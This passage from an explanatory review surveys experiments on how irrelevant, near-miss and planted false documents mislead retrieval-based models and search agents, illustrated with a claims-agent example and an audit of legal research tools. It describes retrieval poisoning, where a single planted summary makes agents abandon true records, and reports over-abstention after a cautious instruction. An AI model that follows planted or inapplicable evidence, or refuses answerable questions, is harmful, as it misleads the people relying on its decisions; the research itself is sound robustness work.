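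The ranking of the four kinds may not hold in other tests. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), researchers changed one document in a set that contained the answer. On medical questions, a conflicting passage lowered accuracy from 35.1 to 22.8 per cent, but across the datasets accuracy was often higher with a negated passage.

In one example from Amiraz and colleagues, the small model Falcon-3-3B was asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". It received a passage naming the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*, followed by one describing *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular but mistaken answer, and it answered with the second film. The second passage had a distracting effect of 0.97 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 0.31 for one with 8 billion and 0.04 for one with 70 billion. Amiraz and colleagues found that largely the same passages are the most distracting for different models,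 and they conclude that the effect depends mainly on the passage and little on the model. But even when passages rank similarly across models, the size of the effect can differ greatly, as it does here.

Irrelevant passages had the highest average distracting effect when the retriever ranked them first, and the effect declined further down the list. Adding a reranker raised the effect in the top five positions. Amiraz and colleagues attribute this to selection. An irrelevant passage reaches the top only if the retriever scores it as a likely answer, and whatever misled the retriever can also mislead the language model. With a reranker, a passage must mislead both systems to rank near the top.

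Rerankers also move useful passages up, so this isn't an argument against them. It does mean that better retrieval leaves fewer but more convincing errors. A reranker would probably keep the three cracked-screen claims at the top, because they match the new claim in almost every detail.

Hard distractors lower accuracy even when the correct passage is present. Amiraz and colleagues paired the correct passage with either a weak distractor, scoring below 0.2, or a hard one, scoring above 0.8. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 81.1 per cent of questions correctly with the correct passage alone, 80.1 per cent with a weak distractor added and 75.2 per cent with a hard one. Across the seven models, hard distractors lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that a disproportionate share of the loss comes with the first tenth of the hard distractors. A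 filter that removes most distractors may therefore recover little of the lost accuracy.

Training can reduce the effect. Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. In half of the examples all five passages were hard distractors, and in the other half one was relevant. This improved accuracy by up to about 7.5 percentage points over training on ordinary search results. The largest gain was on WebQA, where the smaller model scored 49.7 per cent instead of 42.1. Most of that gain came from questions for which none of the five passages was relevant and the model had to use its own knowledge. A claims agent would similarly have to fall back on the written policy when no precedent applied. On one test set, the larger model did worse when a relevant passage was present, scoring 59.8 per cent compared with 62.4 after ordinary training.

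*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a larger model, describes a similar improvement. Irrelevant documents reduced the model's scores on factual questions by 30 to 40 per cent, and training on questions with irrelevant context reduced that drop to 10 per cent.

### True passages about the wrong case

The distractors most similar to a near-miss precedent are true statements about a slightly different subject. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built the 959 multiple-choice questions in *MisleadQA* around such statements. One question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The out-of-scope passage correctly gives the figure for 2016, and a matching false passage gives that same figure for 2015, so both point to the same wrong answer. Each question also includes an option to answer that there is insufficient information.

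The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only questions that each model had answered correctly without any passage.

| Passages shown | How often the model switched to the suggested wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True but out of scope | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True but out of scope, with the correct passage | 0.9% |
| False, with the correct passage | 21.0% |

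False documents need a different remedy from out-of-scope passages. The correct passage contradicts a false one, so the model has to choose between them. But the correct passage is consistent with the out-of-scope one, because wages in 2015 and 2016 can differ, so once the model has both figures it only needs to use the one for the year in question.

This suggests that retrieving even one applicable precedent alongside the near misses could prevent many errors. The benefit would probably be smaller for claims than for wages. The correct passage in this test states the answer outright, but an agent given one denied claim and two approved ones still has to work out which feature separates them.

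OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of the average, because it switched in 72.8 per cent of cases while the other five models averaged 20.6 per cent. Results also varied with the kind of mismatch. Passages about a different person or thing with the same name misled the models 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 7.6 per cent for one set of passages about a different place. The two groups of questions came from different sources, so the kind of mismatch may not explain the whole difference.

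Wang and colleagues also asked the models, in a separate request, whether each passage applied to the question. The models correctly rejected only 62.4 per cent of the out-of-scope passages, even though each one stated its date, place or subject. Even when a model had judged a passage inapplicable, it chose the wrong answer that the passage suggested 20.3 per cent of the time. Because the two requests were separate, the model may not have detected that the passage did not apply while it was answering. The researchers had also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. A designer who adds an applicability check should make sure that the final decision depends on its result.

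Some runs added an instruction to use only applicable passages and otherwise to abstain. When the model had only the out-of-scope passage, the instruction cut the switches from 29.3 to 15.1 per cent, but abstentions rose from 12.2 to 77.9 per cent and correct answers fell from 56.8 to 7.0 per cent. Most of these correct answers were lost because the model followed the instruction, which required it to abstain here. Accuracy also fell, from 98.8 to 93.8 per cent, when the model had the correct passage as well, which should have prevented any loss.

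### When retrieval costs more than it adds

Retrieval can help a model answer questions it would otherwise get wrong, but it can also cause errors on questions the model would otherwise get right. Pandey (2026) measured these two effects separately in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* A question counted as known if the model answered it correctly without retrieval. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model in the main experiment at 7 billion parameters, 18.5 per cent of the questions were known.

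| Questions | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Passage containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0% | 8.0% | 14.6% |
| Known | 100% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

On known questions, the model lost 51.2 points with ordinary retrieval. It lost 41.6 points even with "perfect" retrieval, in which the first passage always contained the answer. Pandey combines the two effects into a net benefit:

Δ = p(unknown) · Δ(unknown) + p(known) · Δ(known)

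With ordinary retrieval, this gives 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, a net loss of 3.0 points. With perfect retrieval, it gives 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6, a net gain of 4.2 points.

The formula also implies that retrieval helps overall only if the share of known questions is below g / (g + h), where g is the number of points retrieval adds on unknown questions and h is the number it loses on known ones. For the 7B model, this limit is 13.5 per cent with ordinary retrieval and 26.0 per cent with perfect retrieval.

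The same arithmetic applies to a claims agent. Suppose an agent decides 90 per cent of claims correctly from the written policy alone, and precedents would correct half of its errors. Precedents would then add 5 percentage points, so retrieval is worthwhile only if they spoil fewer than 5.6 per cent of the decisions that were already right. The more accurate an agent is without precedents, the smaller the share of its correct decisions they can spoil before retrieval does more harm than good. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol almost always agreed with the annotators before it saw any past cases, so it had very little to gain from them.

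Pandey's losses are probably larger than other systems would see. A model can answer a question correctly once by luck, and may then get it wrong after any change to the prompt. Wang and colleagues checked for this on a subset of their questions. When they kept only those that a model answered correctly under three different orderings of the options, the rate of switching to the wrong answer fell from 27.7 to 18.4 per cent. Pandey also required answers to match the expected wording exactly, so a correct but longer answer counted as a failure. Pandey's ordinary retriever was also weak. It searched only about 2 per cent of Wikipedia, and its top five passages contained the answer for 16.3 per cent of questions.

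Even the "perfect" passages may not all have been relevant, since Pandey selected them by searching for the answer's text. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used a similar method and found a matching document for 73.9 per cent of their questions from one dataset. The figure fell to 66.2 per cent after a language model checked whether each document answered the question. For the question of whom Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about, the listed answer was Rihanna, but the matching text mentioned her only as someone who had worked with Icelandic musicians. However, Pandey's results changed by no more than a point when the lowest-scoring 15 per cent of passages were left out, so such errors can't explain most of the loss.

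The more robust finding is that instructions did little to help. In a smaller test, a 3B model answered 19.5 per cent of questions correctly without retrieval, 12.0 per cent when told to answer from the retrieved passages, and 12.5 per cent when Pandey told it to use the passages only if they helped.

### Inside the model

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced how an irrelevant sentence changes an answer, which accuracy figures can't show. They followed the process through the internal computations of five open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

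A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. An attention head is one of many small components in the model that assign weights to earlier tokens and carry information from them to the current position.

The researchers used the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" as their running example. They placed different kinds of context before it and measured how the logit for "Berlin" changed.

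| Kind of context | Example | Change in Berlin's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (contains the answer) | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (names a wrong answer) | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Related (same kind of fact, different country) | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
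| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |

A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so a drop of 2.3 cuts Berlin's probability to about a tenth relative to any token whose logit stays the same. A sentence about computers weakened the right answer almost as much as a false statement about Germany's capital did.

The related sentence raised Berlin's logit, and Kukreja and colleagues say that such context works as a demonstration of the task. This doesn't show that related text is safe, because the table covers only Berlin's logit and the sentence could also raise the logit for "Paris". In a claims decision, a related precedent could demonstrate the task while promoting the wrong outcome.

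The researchers found no sign that the irrelevant sentence causes harm by disrupting what the model knows about Germany. The information they measured at the word "Germany" was effectively unchanged. They then found that the attention heads that normally read answers out of the context attended little to unrelated text, but strongly to candidates of the expected type, such as the name of a city, even when these appeared outside a sentence about capitals.

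This may help explain why near misses are harder to ignore. A sentence about computers contains nothing that could be a capital, but a precedent's label is the type of answer a claims decision requires. Kukreja and colleagues did not test precedents, so the connection is only a hypothesis.

If the answer-reading heads mostly ignore the irrelevant sentence, the damage must come through other parts of the model. To find them, the researchers scored each head h by multiplying two quantities and averaging over many examples:

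s(h) = average of a(h) · max(0, D_clean(h) − D_irrelevant(h))

Here a(h) is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text. D(h) is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the right answer, measured once without the irrelevant text and once with it. A head scores highly if it attends to the irrelevant text and supports the right answer less when that text is present. Kukreja and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

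Without extra context, these heads attend to the question and to the marker at the start of the text. An irrelevant sentence takes some of that attention. The heads then add information related to computers and contribute less support for Berlin. Nearly all the lost support comes from the question contributing less, rather than from the sentence counting directly against Berlin.

As a remedy, the researchers tested blocking these heads from reading the context. A head's output is P + U, where P comes from the context and U from everything else. If a fraction a of the head's attention goes to the context, blocking it removes P and redistributes that attention to everything else, so the output becomes U / (1 − a). When a is 0.4, the question's contribution grows by two thirds. The block therefore removes the distraction and restores some of the support the answer had lost.

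They chose about ten heads in each model, roughly 1 per cent of the total, and excluded heads that also read useful evidence. They then tested the same heads on two sets of mathematics problems, one set of general questions and one of biomedical questions, all with added distractors. Blocking these heads recovered an average of 57 per cent of the accuracy lost to the distractors (range 48.5 to 63.3 per cent). Blocking the top 20 heads, including some that also read useful evidence, recovered only 30.5 per cent.

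In a second intervention, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the final position of one layer with the state from a run without the distractors. This recovered 97.6 per cent on average. They call the intervention an oracle because it requires knowing which texts are distractors and running the model without them. It shows that almost all of the damage passes through one place and can be reversed there, but an operator who knew which texts were irrelevant could delete them instead.

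Blocking the ten heads doesn't require a clean run, but the operator must be able to change the model's internals, so the method can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. It also doesn't identify which context is relevant. It works because the heads that process unrelated text tend to differ from those that process useful evidence. A near-miss precedent resembles useful evidence in everything but the deciding feature, so the heads that process good precedents may process it too, and this method doesn't block those heads.

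### Unrelated text and near misses in larger models

Most of these results come from small open models. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested larger ones on eleven sets of tasks, including question answering, mathematics and simulated customer service. They added either a random document or a hard distractor that a language model had written for the task. The unweighted averages of the eleven scores are as follows.

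| Model | No distractor | Random document | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 57.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 26.8 |

The random document lowered Gemini's score by 6 points and the scores of both small models by at least 12. The hard distractor lowered Gemini's score by 23 points, slightly more than it lowered either small model's. So Gemini, the stronger model, was better than the small models at ignoring unrelated text but not at ignoring text written to resemble the task. On customer-service tasks for a retailer, Gemini's score fell from 74.8 to 70.4 with a random document and to 25.2 with a hard distractor.

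The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 80 per cent, is based on harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. With ordinary averages, the largest fall in the table is 45 per cent. The training results were less encouraging than those of Amiraz and colleagues. Supervised training on examples with distractors made Qwen3-4B worse, but rewarding it for identifying the useful information in its reasoning raised its harmonic mean score with hard distractors from 24.6 to 33.4.

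Distractors that a model is asked to write may be more misleading than those a search would return. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used real documents of 10 to 40 pages. Each of its 270 questions came with the document that answered it, plus either on-topic documents without the answer or random documents of similar length.

| Documents added | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
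|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Two on-topic | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Two random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Four on-topic | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Four random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

On-topic documents lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than random ones did, and the difference was statistically significant when the researchers pooled both sizes. grok-4.3 showed this pattern only with four documents, and gemini-3.5-flash showed no clear difference. These effects are far smaller than those of the hard distractors in the previous experiment. One likely reason is that the right document was always included. In tests by Wang and colleagues, including the right document nearly eliminated the harm from out-of-scope passages.

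Missing evidence can do more harm than irrelevant text. *CUE-R* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.2 on 100 questions that each required combining several facts. The model answered 69 per cent correctly with the original evidence, 48 per cent when the researchers removed some of it and 49 per cent when they replaced it, so the replacement did no measurable harm beyond the loss of the evidence. The groundedness score also fell, from 0.88 to 0.53, so an operator could have detected this failure, whereas the cracked-screen decision would give no such signal.

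Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, found a similar ordering when they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and four other models about some 2,000 public companies. Irrelevant text did less harm than a plausible false description, which they made by inserting the company's name into another company's profile. Larger models were generally more robust to both.

At the other extreme, Gu and colleagues tested a small model, with 1.9 billion parameters and public training data, on questions whose answers appeared in that data. It answered 22.6 per cent correctly with no passage and 19.4 per cent with only a distractor. Adding one distractor to the right passage lowered its accuracy from 49.2 to 44.7 per cent, and adding four lowered it to 37.8, with the right passage furthest from the question.

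Together, these experiments suggest that a model must recognise when a text has nothing to do with the question, which small models often fail to do, and when a closely related text doesn't apply, which remains difficult for larger ones. The experiments by Yao and colleagues fit this account, since labels from near-copies influenced DeepSeek strongly and labels from dissimilar precedents had little effect. Using larger models may therefore reduce absurd errors more than plausible ones.

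None of the distractor experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol resisted the labels of past cases, but their answers still shifted with the facts of those cases. Most of these tests also only let the model answer. Lee, Jo and colleagues gave models tools such as a retriever and a calculator, which raised their scores on tasks without distractors. When distractors were present, the models scored lower with tools than without them. The researchers attribute this partly to the agents trusting the tools' output too much, and partly to early mistakes that the agents carried into later steps.

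## Experiments with agents that search for evidence themselves

An agent with a search tool can open the files of the first three claims, look up the policy or try another query if those claims don't fit. Several experiments test whether agents use these options to recover from bad first results. Most of them plant a false document, which is a different fault from an inapplicable case. An agent can catch a false document by comparing it with other records, but this wouldn't expose the three cracked-screen claims, because they contradict nothing. The findings on how an agent decides that it has enough evidence still apply, because in both situations the agent has something that looks like an answer and would find the problem only by checking further.

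### One false summary among true records

*DRNoise* (2026) describes 100 research tasks built on invented records. In one, the agent must identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. It has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and arrival times to reach the answer, Brindle Components. A second chain of payment and gate records leads to the same company. The researchers then add a short trade review that names a different supplier, leave the rest of the collection unchanged, and run the task again.

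| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The false document lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 points in the four models that did well without it. Qwen3-32B's drop was small, but it solved few tasks even without the document, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

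Conditional deference measures how often the planted answer replaces a right one. If C is the set of tasks an agent solves without the false document, and D is the set on which it gives the planted answer when the document is present, conditional deference is |C ∩ D| / |C|. The measure excludes tasks the agent fails even without the document, and it doesn't count errors unrelated to the planted answer.

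The agent switched to the planted answer even when its searches had returned true evidence. In one run that the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks without the false document, but gave the planted answer on 68 of them when the document was present. In all 68, its searches had returned at least one true record, and in 10 they had returned a complete chain. The agent may have had enough evidence to refute the planted answer in more than 10 cases, because refuting an answer can take less than a complete chain (a single late delivery rules out a supplier). It also searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1.

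The researchers read three of the failed searches in detail. In one, the agent stopped after two searches, when its records still left both answers open. In the other two, it already had a record that refuted the planted answer. In one of these, the planted answer was a supplier called Rook Machining, whose delivery was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. The agent retrieved the record of this late delivery twice, along with records showing that another supplier met every condition, and still answered Rook Machining.

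Instructions to verify helped most when they described the trap. A general instruction to check the answer against the retrieved documents and keep searching raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 tasks to 28. The score rose to 67 with a warning that summaries may state an answer directly and that the underlying records take precedence, and to 64 with a requirement for at least two supporting records. The researchers wrote these last two instructions knowing what they had planted. An operator could write an equally precise instruction for a claims store only after learning that similar claims often differ in accident cover.

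GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when it didn't have to search. With every record for a task already in its context, it solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it.

### When an agent stops checking

*DRNoise* includes a mathematical model of this failure. Suppose that refuting a false answer takes m further checks. Before each one, the agent stops with probability s and gives the false answer. If it completes all m, it answers correctly. It gets that far with probability (1 − s)^m, so

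P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)^m

The same arithmetic can describe an inapplicable precedent. Suppose the seller's agent sees only a one-line summary of each past claim. To discover that the precedents don't apply, it must make three checks (m = 3): open a file to see that the earlier customer had accident cover, look up the new customer to see that this one doesn't, and find the clause that makes cover a condition. If the matching approvals lead it to stop with probability 0.2 before each check, it wrongly pays the claim with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 per cent.

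Allowing 100 searches instead of 10 wouldn't change this figure, because the agent chooses to stop before it reaches the limit. Halving s to 0.1 would lower the figure to 27.1 per cent. Showing the cover status of old and new claims side by side, so that one check was enough, would lower it to 20 per cent. A fuller version of the model allows for searches that find nothing useful. If only half of the searches make progress, the agent pays the claim 70.4 per cent of the time, even with unlimited searches.

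The researchers prove that an agent of this kind can have a perfect score when no false document is present, so a good result on clean tests does not show how it behaves once it has a tempting answer. They did not estimate s or m for any real agent. The simple formula also omits agents that finish checking and still give the false answer, as GPT-5.4 did with Rook Machining. For inapplicable precedents, s could well be higher, since no record conflicts with the approvals. The seller's original procedure requires the agent to decide as soon as three claims agree, which sets s to 1.

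### What further searching turns up

The agent may also be correcting its own mistake. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) motivate *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* with the example of an employee who asks an assistant to recheck a refund rule it got wrong. They recorded wrong answers that models had given to difficult research questions, put each answer back into the conversation and let the model search.

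In a test on about 25 questions per model, agents often left the page with the right answer unopened even when it was placed at the top of the first results. Supplying the decisive passage directly worked better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with supplying an uninformative passage, although Nemotron still searched to its limit without answering in 19 of 51 attempts. In a comparison on 100 questions, returning 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of right documents found by 8.6 points, but accuracy by only 0.5 points (95 per cent interval −5.0 to 6.0).

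In a separate test without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. This resembles a store that holds similar claims but no applicable one. Gemma abstained in 57.8 per cent of its responses and Nemotron in 0.6 per cent.

A new query may not bring new evidence either. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a search in which an agent reworded its query over twelve rounds and got 60 results containing only 28 different documents. The retriever kept returning the same group of passages close to the topic. A claims agent that reworded its query would probably retrieve the same three claims again, because every version would describe a phone with a cracked screen.

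Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, found a similar pattern in seven research agents. After the first few steps, the agents rarely found new relevant documents and kept retrieving ones they had already seen. In one example, the answer was available at step 8, but the agent kept searching until step 23. Other agents stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 per cent of runs.

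Both errors would be expected if agents don't decide when to stop based on what they have found. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports direct evidence of this. Agents correctly judged search results to be useless, but these judgments had little influence on when they stopped searching. The agents only partly followed a written stopping rule, but when a separate step enforced the rule, stopping depended on the evidence. Similarly, in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, models sometimes followed a passage that they had judged inapplicable when asked separately.

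The order of results affects an agent that searches more than a model that receives everything at once. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional document collections and gave ten models three tool calls to answer a question. The first results page held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They detected an order effect in nine models, where putting the document supporting the wrong answer first increased wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 points. When they supplied all the evidence in full, they detected an order effect in only one model.

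Opening the right document was enough to prevent the wrong answer for some models but not for others. With the wrong document first, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but gave it in 43 per cent of the trials where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69 per cent of those. An instruction to open more files might therefore fix one agent's errors but not another's.

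### Irrelevant documents compared with false ones

*DRNoise* contains only false material, so it can't show whether irrelevant material is easier to resist. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested both. It replaced the search tool with a language model that wrote one document for each query, and separately controlled whether the document looked trustworthy, was relevant and was factually correct. Each property in turn held for all, half or none of the documents, while the other two held for all of them. Twelve systems attempted 200 questions from each of two datasets under the seven resulting conditions, for a total of 33,600 runs.

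An irrelevant document was a coherent, accurate text written for some other question. Three of the systems responded to such documents as follows.

| System | Relevant documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | All | 80.2% | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Search-R1 | Half | 67.0% | 33.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Search-R1 | None | 14.5% | 79.2% | 0% | 6.2% |
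| GPT-5-mini, low effort | All | 71.0% | 15.0% | 14.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | Half | 62.7% | 17.5% | 19.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | None | 31.2% | 24.8% | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | All | 63.2% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Half | 57.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | None | 24.0% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 70.0% |

When half the documents were irrelevant, GPT-5-mini lost only 6 to 8 points of accuracy, so it could often recover from a bad result if a later search returned something useful. When none were relevant, Search-R1 mostly gave wrong answers, while GPT-5-mini gave far fewer. At low effort, GPT-5-mini often abstained, and at high effort it kept searching until it reached the limit of 100 calls. An operator could send either case to a person, but searching to the limit costs much more than abstaining.

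Eleven of the twelve systems gave fewer wrong answers when every document was irrelevant than when every document was false. For DR-Tulu, an open research model with 8 billion parameters, the wrong-answer rate was 33.8 per cent with irrelevant documents and 59.1 per cent with false ones. This is mildly encouraging for inapplicable precedents, but the irrelevant documents were about unrelated subjects, like a battery claim returned for a cracked screen. A near-miss precedent is harder to recognise. Rousseau and colleagues also returned only one document per search, so no agent saw three that agreed.

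### Early and late exposure

A research agent that writes a long report has many chances to correct an early mistake. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do so, using 100 research tasks and 5,933 documents that each supported a false conclusion. In one document, an invented feature of a chemistry program solves a known modelling problem, and 92 per cent of research groups have supposedly adopted it. The researchers ran two open-source research systems with three models each, and counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

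Without these documents, no report did so. One document raised the average to 54.7 per cent. Adding more made little difference, with averages of 61.0 per cent for three documents and 58.3 per cent for five. The documents' position in the search results also made little difference.

Timing mattered far more. When the documents appeared in the first list of results, 40.5 per cent of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 85.5 per cent when they appeared in the last list before the agent wrote its report. Later searches therefore seem to prevent many of the errors that bad first results would cause, though far from all. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later evidence may challenge the false document or simply displace it. Displacement would do little to protect a claims agent, because its later searches are likely to return more claims like the first.

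The models could recognise these documents as false. Before the experiment, five models checked each document with a search tool, and the researchers kept only those that all five classified as misleading. Three of these models also powered the research agents. A model can evidently rely on a document as one source among many even if it rejects the same document when checking it is the whole task.

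The way a document was presented also affected whether the agents adopted its claims. Documents written like research papers misled the agents in 61.0 per cent of reports, compared with 37.5 per cent for those written like social media posts. Documents attributed to prestigious institutions did more harm than those attributed to obscure ones. An agent would presumably treat its company's own past decisions as highly authoritative.

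Two defences helped, but unevenly. Without any defence, 60 to 76 per cent of reports from one of the two research systems adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. An instruction to verify important claims reduced this to between 37 and 57 per cent. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20 and 58 per cent, and using both defences reduced it to between 15 and 62 per cent. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false documents again and accept them. A reviewing agent that searched the seller's store would likewise find more approved claims from customers with accident cover.

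### A court that rarely repeated the error

The error rate was far lower in a simulated court. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models act as judges in 120 real US Supreme Court cases. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and excerpts from both sides' arguments. The researchers altered one side's excerpts to misstate a procedural fact, usually what the lower court had decided, and left the correct version in the case record. The judges repeated the error as fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9 per cent, and no model's rate exceeded 7 per cent.

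Access to the correct record probably explains much of the contrast. The judge had a short case file and typically opened every document in it. In *DRNoise*, the agent had to find and combine scattered records. When the study instead put all the records into GPT-5.4's context, the model gave the planted answer on only 8 of 100 tasks, much closer to the court's rate.

The tasks also differed. The false summary in *DRNoise* answered the question, so an agent that believed it could finish immediately, whereas the false statement in court did not settle who should win. The instructions also told the judge to begin by setting out the lower court's holding, which drew attention to the detail the researchers had usually altered.

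The judges may also have remembered the cases. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the low rate doesn't show that the judges checked the record. *DeepStress* gives an idea of how much memory can help. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60 per cent of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a dataset based on Wikipedia. On the other dataset, which covers material that models rarely know, almost no system answered any correctly. No model has memorised the invented suppliers in *DRNoise*, and much the same is true of a company's private claims.

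The use of better models in the court is a less convincing explanation. The court included strong models such as Claude Opus 5, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the error in only 2 to 3 per cent of its rulings, while the closely related DeepSeek V4 Flash had a conditional deference of 98.1 per cent in *DRNoise*. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never repeated the error in the court but often chose the wrong answer in the experiment by Xiao and Yu.

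The rate is uncertain because another model labelled the rulings. Three people rechecked a sample, and a majority of them agreed with the model on only 5 of the 15 rulings it had labelled as repeating the error. Estimates based on each person's own labels ranged from about 0 to 13 per cent, so the rate is probably low by most of these estimates.

Two other tests by the same researchers are closer to the problem of inapplicable precedents, and the models did worse on both. In the first, models managing peer review saw three vague reviews on one side and one specific review on the other, and they followed the vague majority in 48 per cent of decisions. They would have reached the same decision 31 per cent of the time if given only the paper, so the reviews seem to account for about 17 percentage points. The models were swayed by agreement among several weak sources, and a claims agent might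 be swayed by three matching approvals in the same way.

In the second, models wrote parliamentary reports from witnesses' written evidence. The researchers had rewritten one main claim from each of two witnesses to include two limitations, such as the region or period it covered. When a report cited such a claim, it omitted both limitations 47 per cent of the time, so a reader couldn't tell where the claim applied. Stating the chair's duties in the instructions reduced the rate to 33 per cent. The human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as an omission, so these figures are better for comparing instructions than for estimating how often models omit limitations.

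## Deployed tools, court records and the people who check them

In an experiment, researchers know which text is misleading because they put it there. With a deployed tool, someone has to find the errors by comparing the answer with the cited source, and sometimes with sources the tool didn't cite. Law is a good field for studying these errors because lawyers cite their authorities in public filings and opposing lawyers have a reason to check them.

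### The 2024 audit of legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three commercial products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. Each searches a legal database and has a language model write an answer with citations. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

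The researchers registered their 202 questions in advance so they couldn't favour the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law, some from bar exams. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or the date, for example because appeals courts disagreed or a newer decision had replaced an older one. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

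People with legal training graded every answer. An answer was accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it, and incomplete if the tool refused or cited nothing. It was hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Hallucinated answers include faithful summaries of a case from the wrong jurisdiction, which would usually pass an automatic groundedness check. A second grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original grades on 85.4 per cent of a sample of 48 answers.

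| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Share of hallucinations involving inapplicable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 38% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% |

The last column shows the share of hallucinations in which the tool relied on a source from the wrong jurisdiction, court or statute, or on a case that had since been overruled. Multiplied by the hallucination rate, this comes to about 6 per cent of all questions for Lexis+ AI, 8 per cent for Westlaw and 6 per cent for Ask Practical Law. The tools therefore differed much less in how often they made this kind of error than in their overall error rates. Westlaw's extra errors came mostly from faulty reasoning about sources that often seemed relevant.

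These shares are rough because Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model, and because one wrong answer could have several causes. Some errors they attributed to poor retrieval also look like near misses. For example, when they asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a definition of "moral turpitude", a separate legal term.

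In many of the published examples, the cited source contradicts the answer.

| Tool | What the answer said | What it cited |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Under *Arturo D.*, police may search a car for a driver's missing identity documents | *People v. Lopez*, which overturned *Arturo D.* |
| Ask Practical Law AI | The "undue burden" test applies to state abortion laws | Three articles that discuss the overturning of the cases behind that test |
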